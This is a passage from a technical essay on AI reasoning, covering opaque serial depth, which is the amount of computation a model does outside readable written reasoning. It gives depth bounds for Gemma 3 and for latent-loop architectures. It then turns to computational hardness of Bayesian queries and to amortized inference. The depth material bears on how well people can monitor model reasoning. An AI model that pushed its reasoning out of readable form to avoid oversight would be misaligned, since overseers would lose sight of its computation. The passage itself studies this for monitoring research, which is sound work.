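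Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The size limit excludes lookup tables, which could otherwise compute any function at shallow depth. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of this computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. If a model's written reasoning counts as readable, an ordinary transformer has the opaque serial depth of one forward pass.

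Their worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each hidden neuron replaces negative results with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights in parallel, adds them in two rounds of pairs and applies the function, which takes 4 steps.
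- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them in two rounds, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models. In their calculation, T is the length of the text in tokens (words or word fragments).

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
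| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps. These figures are upper bounds because a shallower equivalent circuit may exist, and finding the shallowest one is probably intractable.

The figures overstate how much reasoning fits into a pass. The smallest model has 26 layers, so each layer accounts for about 170 steps, and most of those steps add up long lists of numbers. The figures also depend on which gates are allowed. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function of two 32-bit values as a gate. Under that rule, the layers of the same model come to at most 1,922 steps, less than half the earlier bound, so figures can be compared only if they are calculated under the same rule.

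Sheffield and colleagues replace the polynomial limit on size with a cap of 10²⁶ gates. The cap rules out a table of all 2¹⁵⁶'⁸⁰⁰ evidence patterns, but it allows a circuit that solves the 50-coin case by exhaustive search, which needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ gates and a depth of less than 100. Brute force on a small instance therefore counts as shallow computation under this definition.

Loops change the depth bound much more than size or text length does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare architectures by how their depth grows with the number of layers L, the width D and the text length T. The last row of their comparison covers models that feed their internal state back in as the next input for K steps instead of outputting a word.

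| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |

With 1,000 latent steps, the bound for a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. If a model can also store unreadable memories and process them again in later queries, L, D and T no longer give any bound.

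Some loops in code can be computed without a long chain of dependent steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, has an equivalent parallel form with only a logarithmic increase in depth. They find that no open-weight model with written reasoning exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly over recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write longer reasoning.

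What counts as readable is a matter of judgment. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole passage over several rounds, passes both text and continuous internal values between rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore classify it as having high opaque depth, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that it keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning.

### Shallow, serial and infeasible queries

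Size and depth together sort posterior queries into three classes, and simple Bayesian networks provide an example of each.

Suppose a disease has forty possible symptoms that are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. The posterior log odds of the disease are then the prior log odds plus one term for each symptom. A weighted sum followed by a logistic function gives the exact posterior, so this is a shallow query.

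Suppose we observe all the coins in Cooper's network of coin flips and logic gates and ask about the last variable. A program can compute the nodes in order and finish in as many steps as there are nodes. Theorists expect that no general method can compress such a calculation into a shallow circuit of polynomial size. This is a serial query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another problem thought to be serial, planning in a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices with uncertain outcomes. If so, a predictor with few layers would also struggle to do much planning in one pass.

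If we instead observe that the last variable is true and ask about a coin, the network is the same, but the query is at least as hard as satisfiability. The worst cases are infeasible, meaning that no computation of realistic size answers them reliably.

| Class | One shallow pass | A loop of feasible length |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Answers it | Adds nothing |
| Serial | Fails once the chain outgrows the layers | Answers it |
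| Infeasible | Fails | Also fails |

Only serial queries create training pressure toward loops. A proof that inference in a model is NP-hard shows that some of its queries are infeasible, assuming P ≠ NP, and looping does not help a network on those. NP-hardness alone is therefore no reason to expect a trained predictor to develop internal iteration.

Even very simple loops are enough for serial queries. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) proves that one artificial neuron, applied repeatedly to the input and its own earlier outputs, can simulate any threshold circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s². It can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation.

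Magen and colleagues show that a learner can efficiently find such a loop from complete records of the intermediate steps, but that learning it from final answers alone is hard if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist. A predictor trained on outcomes with the log score is given only final answers. This weakens the inference from "a loop would lower the loss" to "training will produce a loop", although the hardness is again a worst-case result, so some useful loops may still be easy to learn.

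### Easy instances of hard problems

The three classes apply to individual queries, and a model with infeasible queries usually has many queries in the other two classes. For example, if the evidence in the clause network is a single clause, 7/8 of all assignments satisfy it and the posterior can be computed directly.

Other patterns take long chains of deduction but no guessing. Four clauses can force x₁ to be true by combining "x₁" with every possible pair of literals on two other coins. Four more can force x₂. The clause "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" then forces x₃, a similar clause on x₂ and x₃ forces x₄, and so on. With 1,000 coins, this takes 998 deductions in sequence and leaves exactly one satisfying assignment, so the posterior is 1/2. Adding a clause that contradicts the values of the last three coins lowers it to 0. A program can work through thousands of such implications quickly even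 if they come in no particular order, but a network with a few dozen layers probably isn't deep enough to do the same.

Satisfiability solvers combine this kind of deduction with guesses, and record a new clause when a guess leads to a contradiction. They take exponential time in the worst case but often finish quickly on large formulas from engineering. A formula that a solver settles in a feasible number of steps is a serial query, even though it belongs to an NP-hard family. The solver's answer also gives a usable estimate of the probability on the clause network. If the formula has no solutions, 0 is exact, and otherwise 3/4 is off by at most 1/4. A predictor with an internal loop could therefore gain accuracy on such queries.

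## Average-case hardness: planted problems and cryptography

Amortized training gets its queries by running the model forward, and in the clause network this almost never produced hard formulas. But in some other models, nearly every draw gives a query that nobody knows how to answer efficiently.

### The planted clique

A clique is a group of people who all know each other. In a planted clique problem, a fair coin toss for each pair among n people decides whether they know each other. Then k people chosen at random are all introduced to each other. The query is whether a particular person belongs to this planted group, given the whole graph of acquaintances.

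Suppose there are a million people and the clique has 100 members. The chance that any other group of 100 is fully connected is about 2 × 10⁻²², so each person's true posterior probability of membership is practically 0 or 1. Counting acquaintances barely helps find the clique. An outsider knows about 500,000 people, give or take 500, and a member knows about 50 more. For someone who knows 501,000 people, the count raises the probability of membership from 0.0001 to about 0.00012.

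*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of such problems, gives the general thresholds. Without planting, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members, or 40 for a million people. Exhaustive search can identify a planted clique slightly larger than that, but its running time grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be at least a constant fraction of √n, and √n is 1,000 for a million people.

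One fast iterative method, approximate message passing, works down to about √(n/e), or 607 for a million people. Going lower takes guesswork. Guess one member and keep only the people that person knows. If the guess is right, the rest of the clique stays and about half of the outsiders drop out, which lowers the threshold by a factor of √2. With 10,000 people and a clique of 50, the threshold is 61, and one correct guess brings it down to about 43. A random guess is correct once in 200 tries. With a million people and a clique of 100, the method needs six correct guesses, and only about one in 4 × 10¹⁹ groups of six mutual acquaintances lies inside the clique. (The thresholds are exact only for very large n, so these figures are approximate.)

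### Evidence that the gap is real

Nobody can currently prove that finding smaller cliques is hard, even assuming P ≠ NP. The evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns low-degree polynomials. The polynomials have one variable for each pair of people, equal to 1 if the two know each other and 0 if they don't. The number of acquainted pairs is then a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. If k grows more slowly than √n by a factor of some power of n, polynomials of degree up to nearly (log n)² estimate who is in the clique essentially no better than assigning everyone a probability of k/n. If k grows faster than √n by a factor of some power of n, degree 1 is enough to detect the clique and a constant degree is enough to identify its members. Polynomials of degree around log n can approximate many of the best known algorithms, so their failure for smaller k suggests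 that those algorithms fail there too.

This rule of thumb has exceptions. Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that, for a certain class of symmetric, noisy problems, if low-degree polynomials fail, so does every polynomial-time algorithm. Other researchers refuted the conjecture about seven years later, although Wein lists dozens of problems where the polynomials match the best known algorithms. The planted clique problem was never in Hopkins's class because it is noiseless, in the sense that every pair inside the clique is certain to be connected. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) concludes that low-degree bounds give no principled reason to believe that the planted clique problem is hard.

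Other evidence comes from lower bounds on statistical query algorithms, which can ask for the average of any function over the data, with some error, but never see an individual data point. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, proved a nearly optimal lower bound for such algorithms on a two-sided version of the problem, with cliques well below √n. They note that the framework covers local search, simulated annealing and Markov chain methods. But *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, statistical query and low-degree lower bounds imply each other, so the two should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

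Researchers have also reduced the planted clique problem to other problems, such as finding a direction of high variance in data when the direction involves only a few variables (sparse PCA). A fast algorithm for any of these problems would also find planted cliques. These reductions tie many problems to one assumption, but they don't make the assumption more likely to be true. Recent work still depends on conjectures of this kind. For example, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026), which covers graphs with several planted cliques, relies on one to infer a claim about running time from the failure of polynomials. The most persuasive evidence for the assumption may be that decades of work have not produced a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n.

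### Parity equations with errors

A second example, which involves noise, has a million hidden bits, each set by a fair coin flip, and ten million reports. Each report covers three randomly chosen bits and indicates whether an odd number of them are 1. If all the reports are correct, Gaussian elimination recovers the bits by adding equations until the unknowns cancel. This takes many dependent steps but only polynomial time, so a loop could answer the query.

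Now suppose each report is wrong with probability 0.05. Each bit appears in about 30 reports, so the evidence still determines almost all the bits. But elimination no longer works, because errors accumulate when it adds equations. A sum of 20 equations is correct only 56 percent of the time, and a sum of 100 is correct barely more than half the time. According to Wein, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can even distinguish such reports from random answers when there are far fewer than n^(3/2) of them, which is a billion here.

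The true posterior for almost every bit is therefore close to 0 or 1, while all known efficient methods estimate it at about 0.5. Their excess loss is about 0.693 per query on practically every draw. So hard queries can dominate the training loss here, unlike in the clause network, and if they still fail to produce iteration, rarity is not the reason.

### Easy to sample, hard to condition

Cryptography gives stronger results, because one-way functions are by definition hard to invert on typical inputs. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) applies them to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove it in small steps. Users often want to condition on a measurement, for example to reconstruct a medical image from an incomplete scan. The paper proves that, if one-way functions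 exist, then for some diffusion models generating samples is fast but no polynomial-time algorithm can sample conditionally on a measurement.

Their construction works as follows.

1. Take a one-way function f whose inputs and outputs are strings of +1s and −1s. Draw a random string s and output the pair (s, f(s)). This is easy, but anyone who sees only f(s) must invert f to find s.
2. A diffusion model also needs the score at every noise level. At intermediate levels, many different pairs blur together, so computing the score might itself be hard. The encoding therefore has to change.
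3. Turn each bit of s into a normal variable centered at R or −R. Turn each bit of f(s) into a normal variable restricted to a grid of points with spacing ε. For +1, the grid consists of the multiples of ε. For −1, it lies halfway between them.
4. Noise well above ε hides the position of the grid, so the coordinates look independent and the score is easy to compute. Noise well below R leaves the signs of s readable, so a network can read off s, compute f(s) and use the score for that one string. R is much larger than ε, so these two ranges cover all noise levels, and a network of polynomial size is enough.
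5. Now measure only the coordinates that encode f(s), with noise much smaller than ε. The measurement reveals f(s), and a correct conditional sample contains an s that produces it. A fast conditional sampler would therefore invert f.

The sampler in this argument only has to be roughly right on 90 percent of the measurements that the model produces, so the difficulty does not come from a few unusual measurements. Gupta and colleagues point out that constant-depth circuits can compute many candidate one-way functions f, so the result also holds for shallow networks.

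Rejection sampling solves the problem, but slowly. It draws x from the model and accepts it with probability exp(−‖Ax − y‖²/2β²), where y is the measurement, A is the measurement matrix and β is the noise level. With m measured numbers, it needs up to about (C/β)ᵐ tries for some constant C. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, every algorithm needs time exponential in m on some such models. On those models, the exponent for rejection sampling is larger only by a factor of about log log d, where d is the number of coordinates of x, so no algorithm does much better.

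Conversely, as *Average-Case Complexity* explains, Impagliazzo and Luby showed that if one-way functions do not exist, then for most outputs of any efficient sampling program, an efficient algorithm can sample, with nearly the correct probabilities, the random choices that could have produced that output. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) uses this kind of inversion for posterior sampling. The fraction of many such samples in which a statement is true estimates its posterior probability. So models that are easy to run forward but hard to query on typical evidence exist if and only if one-way functions do.

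### Rough estimates and single measurements

The construction does not rule out fast conditional sampling on better-behaved data. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, argue that the difficulty may lie only in finding the right region. In a simplified version of the hard case, an estimate within distance 1/3 of the true x determines s, which leaves only sampling from a normal distribution. They prove that sampling is efficient when the logarithm of the density curves downward everywhere, which rules out separate peaks. Near-downward curvature around typical data points is enough if a rough first estimate is available, and older reconstruction methods often provide one for medical scans. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) points to a related difficulty, that accurate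 sampling within separate regions does not combine into an accurate overall distribution.

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that conditioning on even a single measurement can be hard. Its model draws a string of +1s and −1s at random, and the measurement requires a weighted sum of the entries to be close to zero. Finding such a string amounts to splitting a list of integers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and its proof requires specially chosen, exponentially large weights, so we can infer little from it about typical evidence.

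### Where such queries could arise

A predictor that accepts statements in natural language and code could receive these queries directly. Suppose the context contains the 256-bit digest of a secret string under a standard hash function, and the query is whether the string's first bit is 1. If the string is random, the only known general approach is to try around 10⁷⁷ candidates. But if it is one of a million common passwords, a short program can hash each one and compare the result with the digest. The same hash function can therefore give easy or infeasible queries, depending on the prior over strings.

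Inferring a program from its outputs can be just as hard. If one-way functions exist, a short program with a secret 128-bit seed can print bits that look random to any efficient test. A few hundred bits of output are enough to determine the seed, so the exact posterior would predict later bits almost with certainty. An efficient predictor can do no better than assign each of those bits a probability of 0.5. This matters for the Scientist AI, whose world model is supposed to find the theories behind its data.

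Tracing a physical process back to its starting point is less often hard in this sense. Once a drop of ink has been stirred into water, measurements contain very little information about where the drop landed. The true posterior is vague, so a vague answer adds almost nothing to the loss. Computation becomes the bottleneck only if the measurements preserve the information in scrambled form, as the noisy parity reports do.

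One objection is that natural data rarely encode cryptographic functions. Gupta and colleagues describe their distribution as not very "nice" and note that people run approximate conditional samplers every day with decent results. The objection is convincing for medical images but weaker for text, because software logs and web pages contain digests, public keys and encrypted messages designed to resist inversion. It also doesn't cover the planted clique or the parity reports, which involve no cryptographic design. Wein sees no strong practical motivation for the planted clique, though he thinks sparse PCA captures some real difficulties. He adds that statistical-computational gaps are typical where the number of unknowns grows with the data, and tend to be absent where plenty of data come from a fixed distribution.

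Training prepares a network's weights for one particular model, an advantage that these hardness results may not account for. The theory of preprocessing by Cadoli and colleagues addresses this for worst-case queries. *A theory of average-case compilability in knowledge representation* (Chen, 2003) extends it to the average case, which is closer to the setting of amortized training. For the construction by Gupta and colleagues, preparation does not help if f resists attackers who hold any polynomial amount of advice about it. This assumption is common in cryptography but stronger than resistance to programs without such advice.

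### What training can reward

Montanari and Vu (2025), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, studied training when the exact answer cannot feasibly be computed. Their data are matrices uuᵀ, where u is a vector with k nonzero entries of equal size and random signs. These matrices are easy to generate, but a diffusion model has to estimate them from noisy copies. Under a widely held conjecture, when the noise is high enough, no polynomial-time estimator does noticeably better than a constant guess. Montanari and Vu proved that some estimators come extremely close to the lowest loss polynomial-time methods can reach, yet generate samples very far from the true distribution. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to rule these estimators out. A designer who knew the structure could avoid the problem by training the model to generate u first.

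The same applies to a predictor given the parity reports. It can answer 0.5 in one forward pass, and if the conjecture is right, no feasible number of further steps improves on that, so training would not favor a loop. Whether 0.5 is an acceptable answer is a question about calibration. If the conjecture is wrong, a network might discover an algorithm that people have missed, but it would have to do so through training on final answers alone.

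Pressure toward iteration appears on the feasible side of these gaps, where more steps do improve the answer. Many methods for planted problems look for a signal in the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which they can bring out by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Suppose the matrix has a million rows, the noise eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the signal has eigenvalue 1 + ε. The signal stands out after about 20 multiplications if ε = 1, 145 if ε = 0.1, and 1,390 if ε = 0.01. A network with few layers could handle the first case but probably not the last, whereas a loop could handle all three.

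The clique of 50 among 10,000 people is another such case. About 200 guesses, each followed by a fast check, should be enough to find it, and a network that learned this procedure would be running a search.

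## When stored answers are accurate enough

Learning to find planted cliques by guessing lowers a network's excess loss only if planted cliques come up in training. The excess loss is the sum of w(e) × D(pₑ, qₑ), where w(e) is how often query e comes up and D(pₑ, qₑ) is the error on it, so errors on queries that never come up add nothing.

### Storing the commonest answers

Suppose there are 10⁹ possible queries and a predictor stores correct answers to the 10⁶ commonest. Under Zipf's law with exponent 1, which word frequencies roughly follow, the query of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The stored queries then account for

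(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10⁶) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10⁹) ≈ 14.39 / 21.30 ≈ 0.676

of all queries, or about 68 percent. If all queries are equally common, they account for 0.1 percent.

| Stored answers | Share covered, Zipf | Share covered, uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 67.6% | 0.1% |
| 10⁷ | 78.4% | 1% |
| 10⁸ | 89.2% | 10% |

With exponent 2, a table of 10⁶ answers would miss only about six queries in ten million.

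Suppose the predictor answers 0.5 to every query it has not stored, while the true posteriors are 0.9 or 0.1. Each such answer has an excess loss of 0.368, and together they add 0.119 to the average loss under Zipf's law with exponent 1. Storing one more answer would lower the average by only about 0.00000002, while a procedure that answered all the remaining queries would lower it by the full 0.119, about seven million times as much. Rare queries can therefore matter a great deal if one procedure handles many of them, even though each has little effect alone. The case for internal iteration depends on whether such a procedure exists and whether it needs more serial steps than the network has layers.

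The size of the table is a bigger constraint here than the amount of training data. In a run of 3 × 10¹¹ samples, the length Walecki and colleagues used, the query of rank 10⁶ would appear about 14,000 times and the rarest query about 14 times, which is still enough for a rough estimate of a probability.

### Maps that extend to new queries

A trained network can also answer queries it has never seen if the posterior follows a simple enough rule. The disease with forty independent symptoms has about 1.1 × 10¹² possible symptom patterns, but 41 numbers determine every answer. Changing one symptom shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, so similar patients have similar answers and a network can interpolate between them. Interpolation fails for parity because changing a single bit reverses the answer.

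A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the posterior. A thousand coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but only the number of heads matters for estimating the coin's bias, and it has 1,001 possible values.

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, tested whether a network finds such summaries without help. They used a standard psychological model of quick two-way choices, in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. The unknowns are the speed of the build-up, the distance between the boundaries and the time spent on anything other than deciding. The network had to compress each data set, which held 200 choices and their reaction times, into three numbers. A separate statistical model could use those numbers to predict the mean reaction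 time, the variance of the reaction times and the proportion of correct answers, all with correlations above 0.9. A classical formula for the choice model uses the same three statistics.

The network was also about as accurate as a Markov chain sampler. Its typical error was 0.113 for the speed and 0.076 for the distance, compared with 0.115 and 0.081 for the sampler. Wu and colleagues left out of the comparison the 29 of 500 test data sets on which the sampler failed to converge. The network's posterior for the distance was slightly wider than the sampler's, with a standard deviation of 0.076 instead of 0.068.

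Networks can also reuse answers to smaller queries. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) proposed learning local conditional distributions that run a Bayesian network backwards, from observations to causes. On the lawn, one learned table would give the probability of each combination of sprinkler and rain when the grass is wet, which is 0.138 for both, 0.292 for the sprinkler alone and 0.570 for rain alone. A second table would give the probability of clouds for each combination, which is 0.444, 0.048 and 0.878 in the same order. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.576, the exact probability of clouds given wet grass. The table for clouds also works when the grass is dry, so a neural network can learn it once and use it for both queries. But each reuse takes a step, and a long chain of reuses may not fit into one forward pass.

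Low treewidth limits how many steps are necessary. On a chain of 1,000 yes/no variables, each link is a table with four entries. Multiplying neighboring tables in pairs halves the number of tables, so ten rounds are enough to connect the two ends. A network with a few dozen layers has enough layers to do this.

Sometimes one finding nearly determines the answer. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.01 and a test result is 10,000 times as likely in patients who have it. That result alone raises the probability to 0.990. If all other findings together change the odds by at most a factor of three, ignoring them adds at most 0.012 to the loss. This shortcut requires a finding that is easy to compute from the input. In a planted clique problem, the graph determines which vertices belong to the clique, but no known quick calculation finds them.

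### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

Researchers split the error of an amortized answer into two parts. Let x be the evidence, z the unknowns and p(z | x) the true posterior. A network can output only certain kinds of distribution, for example independent normal distributions. Let q* be the best distribution of that kind for this x, and q the one the network returns. Then

approximation gap = KL(q* ‖ p)

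amortization gap = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. A predictor that gives one probability for a yes/no statement can express every possible answer, so its approximation gap is zero and all of its error is amortization gap.

Finding q* means running an optimizer on a single query, so the amortization gap measures how much iterating on that query could improve the network's answer without changing the answer's form.

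Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps in models that pair a generator, which produces images from hidden variables, with an encoder, which infers the hidden variables from an image. They ran a separate optimizer on each image until the result stopped improving, and estimated the remaining error with long sampling runs. The results below are for independent normal distributions, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

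| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Color photographs, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 |

For photographs, a more flexible distribution cut the approximation gap to 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. Part of the amortization gap came from the encoder's size. Widening the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer reduced the amortization gap for clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09, without any iteration.

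The encoders also overfitted, and a larger encoder did worse on new images than a more flexible distribution. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) likewise argues that overly expressive encoders generalize poorly, and recommends limiting their capacity. Overfitting is less of a concern for a predictor that can keep drawing new training queries from a simulator. The gap sizes don't carry over directly either, because these encoders had only a few layers and the log score uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q).

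### When one function can serve every observation

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when the amortization gap can close completely. They considered models in which each observation xₙ has its own hidden variable zₙ, and compared fitting a separate approximation to each zₙ with learning a single function from xₙ to the approximation. They proved that, in general, the single function can match the separate fits only in simple hierarchical models, where the hidden variables are linked only through shared parameters θ and each observation depends only on θ and its own hidden variable.

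Their worked example has zₙ drawn from a standard normal distribution and xₙ from a normal distribution with mean θ + τzₙ and variance σ². The best estimate of zₙ is

τ/(σ² + τ²) × (xₙ − x̄),

where x̄ is the average of all observations. If τ = σ = 1, an observation of 5 in a data set with average 3 gives an estimate of 1. Since x̄ is the same for every observation, the function is a straight line, and three learned numbers (its slope, its intercept and a common variance) are enough for any number of observations. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, the learned function reached the same optimum in about a tenth of the time.

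For other models, the network needs more input. In one time series, each hidden variable depended on the previous observation. A small network that received both xₙ₋₁ and xₙ closed the gap, but a much larger one that received only xₙ did not. In a hidden Markov model, where each hidden variable depends on the one before, every observation affects every hidden variable to a different degree. In some models, no function of only part of the data closes the gap.

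This result does not limit what one forward pass can do, because, as Margossian and Blei note, a function that reads the whole data set closes the gap trivially. A predictor reads all of its evidence, so the theorem leaves open only how large and deep the network must be in practice. Margossian and Blei also suggest running a few steps of separate optimization on the amortized answer to see whether it improves. A developer could use this test to find out whether iteration would fix a predictor's remaining errors, although on difficult problems an improvement may take many steps to appear.

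### Measurements from 2026

Networks sometimes miss even simple rules. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, trained networks to infer 64 unknown means from ten noisy observations each. The exact answer for each mean depends only on the average of its ten observations. After 100,000 simulated training examples, the standard method still had not learned some of the means at all, and the network returned roughly the prior for those. If the noise has unit variance, this raises the expected loss by ½ ln 11, or about 1.2 nats, for each unlearned mean.

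Olischläger and colleagues attribute the failure to training two connected networks together. A summary network compresses the data, and an inference network turns the summary into a posterior. If part of the summary carries no information, the inference network learns to ignore it. The gradient that would improve that part passes through the inference network, so it almost vanishes and the part stays uninformative. When they added a second loss that trains some of the summary numbers to estimate the unknowns directly, the gap closed.

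The extra loss also helped on simulated images of gravitational lenses, where a massive object bends the light of a galaxy behind it. This problem has 17 unknown quantities, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well the summary preserved the worst-preserved combination of them. The extra loss raised the score from 0.61 for one type of inference network and 0.73 for another to at least 0.87 for both. It did not help much on a model of how mice exchange gut microbes, where the choice of summary network made more difference. A large amortization gap is therefore weak evidence that a query needs more depth, because the network may have missed a shallow solution.

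Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*, tested point estimates, meaning single best guesses instead of full posteriors. Each task had 20 unknown regression coefficients and 10 to 30 observations, and the true coefficients always came from one of K fixed lists. The squared error of their best network rose with K, from 0.351 at K = 5 to 0.987 at K = 10 and 7.112 at K = 50. They describe the networks as close to optimal for small K. But the lists are so far apart that even ten observations would almost always identify the right one, so the exact posterior mean should have an error near zero. A program could compare the data with all 50 lists in parallel. This error too probably reflects what training found and not a limit on depth. (Always guessing zero would give an error of about 180,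 so the network had still learned most of the structure.)

Some posteriors are easy to learn even though the simulation takes a lot of compute. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated person's choices to infer how many steps ahead that person plans. The compute needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps. Dubey and colleagues computed exact posteriors for the training data and trained a network to reproduce them in one pass. When they used the network to rank experiments by how informative they would be, the ranking was close to the exact one. In one setting the unknown had only three possible values, so the network had little to output.

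### Data that the simulator would not produce

A low training loss guarantees little about queries that were rare in training. Suppose a type of query makes up one in a million queries in training and one in ten after deployment, and the network's excess loss on it is 5. That excess loss adds 0.000005 to the average loss in training but 0.5 to the average loss after deployment.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, contrasts trained networks with Markov chain methods. A Markov chain that converges returns the posterior under the assumed model, even when that model describes reality badly. A network that receives data unlike its training simulations can return an answer that is not the posterior under any model. The library can flag unusual cases by comparing learned summaries of real and simulated data, and a user could then run a slower sampler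 on them.

The effect of a shift between training and test data depends on what changes. Shreshtth and colleagues trained networks with normally distributed noise, then tested them with skewed noise and multi-peaked noise. Their best network's error was 0.815 with the original noise, 0.799 with skewed noise and 0.963 with multi-peaked noise. The skewed noise had the same mean and variance as the original, so it was a mild test.

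Outliers are more damaging. In the choice model that Wu and colleagues studied, the time not spent deciding must be shorter than the fastest reaction, so one accidental key press can distort the estimate. The exact posterior has the same weakness. When Wu and colleagues contaminated the training simulations with data from a distribution that often produces extreme values, the network tolerated a much larger share of outliers, because it had effectively learned the posterior of a different model that allows for accidents. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead learn a model of the difference between simulation and reality from several unlabeled real observations. They report better results than earlier methods on benchmarks with misspecified simulators.

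Iterating on each query could help with unfamiliar evidence, because a procedure that computes its answer from the probabilistic model does not depend on having seen similar cases. Ordinary training does not push a network to learn iteration for this purpose, since unfamiliar evidence by definition contributes almost nothing to the training loss. Adding unusual queries to the training set would create that pressure.

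### Reuse in human reasoning

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, proposed that people may also answer probability questions by reusing earlier computations. If so, people's answers to related queries should be correlated.

A later experiment tested this prediction with natural scenes. Participants answered two queries about a scene, and the researchers varied the structure of the first. That structure systematically affected answers to the second query, but only when the two queries were related, which a general tendency to be influenced by earlier questions would not explain. In a further test, the researchers put participants under mental load and also found evidence that people carry over summaries of earlier inferences.

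*A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to the long-standing puzzle of why people sometimes underweight new data and sometimes underweight prior probabilities. It proposes that people have a limited recognition model, a learned map from queries to posteriors, that adapts to the queries they usually meet.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a person can attend to only one of the two terms in the posterior log odds, the prior or the evidence. If prior probabilities hardly varied in past queries but the evidence did, attending to the evidence gives the smallest average error. On a new query where both terms are 1, the person answers 0.73, although the correct posterior is 0.88. Someone whose past queries had varied priors and weak evidence would instead neglect the evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues report an experiment in which changing the distribution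 of queries shifted people between the two errors, as the theory predicts.

The two lines of evidence do not apply equally to a trained predictor. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor has no memory between queries, so it cannot carry an answer over from the previous question. Training does adapt it to the distribution of queries, so a predictor of limited size should show the kind of errors that Dasgupta and colleagues describe. But their experiment measures only behavior, and people might make the same errors by stopping an iterative method early.

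### Queries built from many parts

A common reply to the argument from stored answers is that queries are compositional, meaning they combine familiar parts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially while the training data do not. With 1,000 yes/no variables, there are about 3.6 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 to observe and assign their values. Even 3 × 10¹¹ different training samples would cover only about one of these patterns in 10³⁶.

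The reply is right about lookup tables, but that does not mean the network must iterate. As the forty-symptom disease shows, the number of combinations does not determine how many dependent steps each answer takes. Composition creates pressure toward loops only when it makes queries serial, so that each step needs the result of the one before. For example, a query might ask for the result of following five links through a network of a million entities, with 100 types of link to choose from at each step. There are 10¹⁶ such queries but at most 10⁸ stored links, so a predictor that stores the links and follows them one at a time needs far less memory than one that stores every answer.

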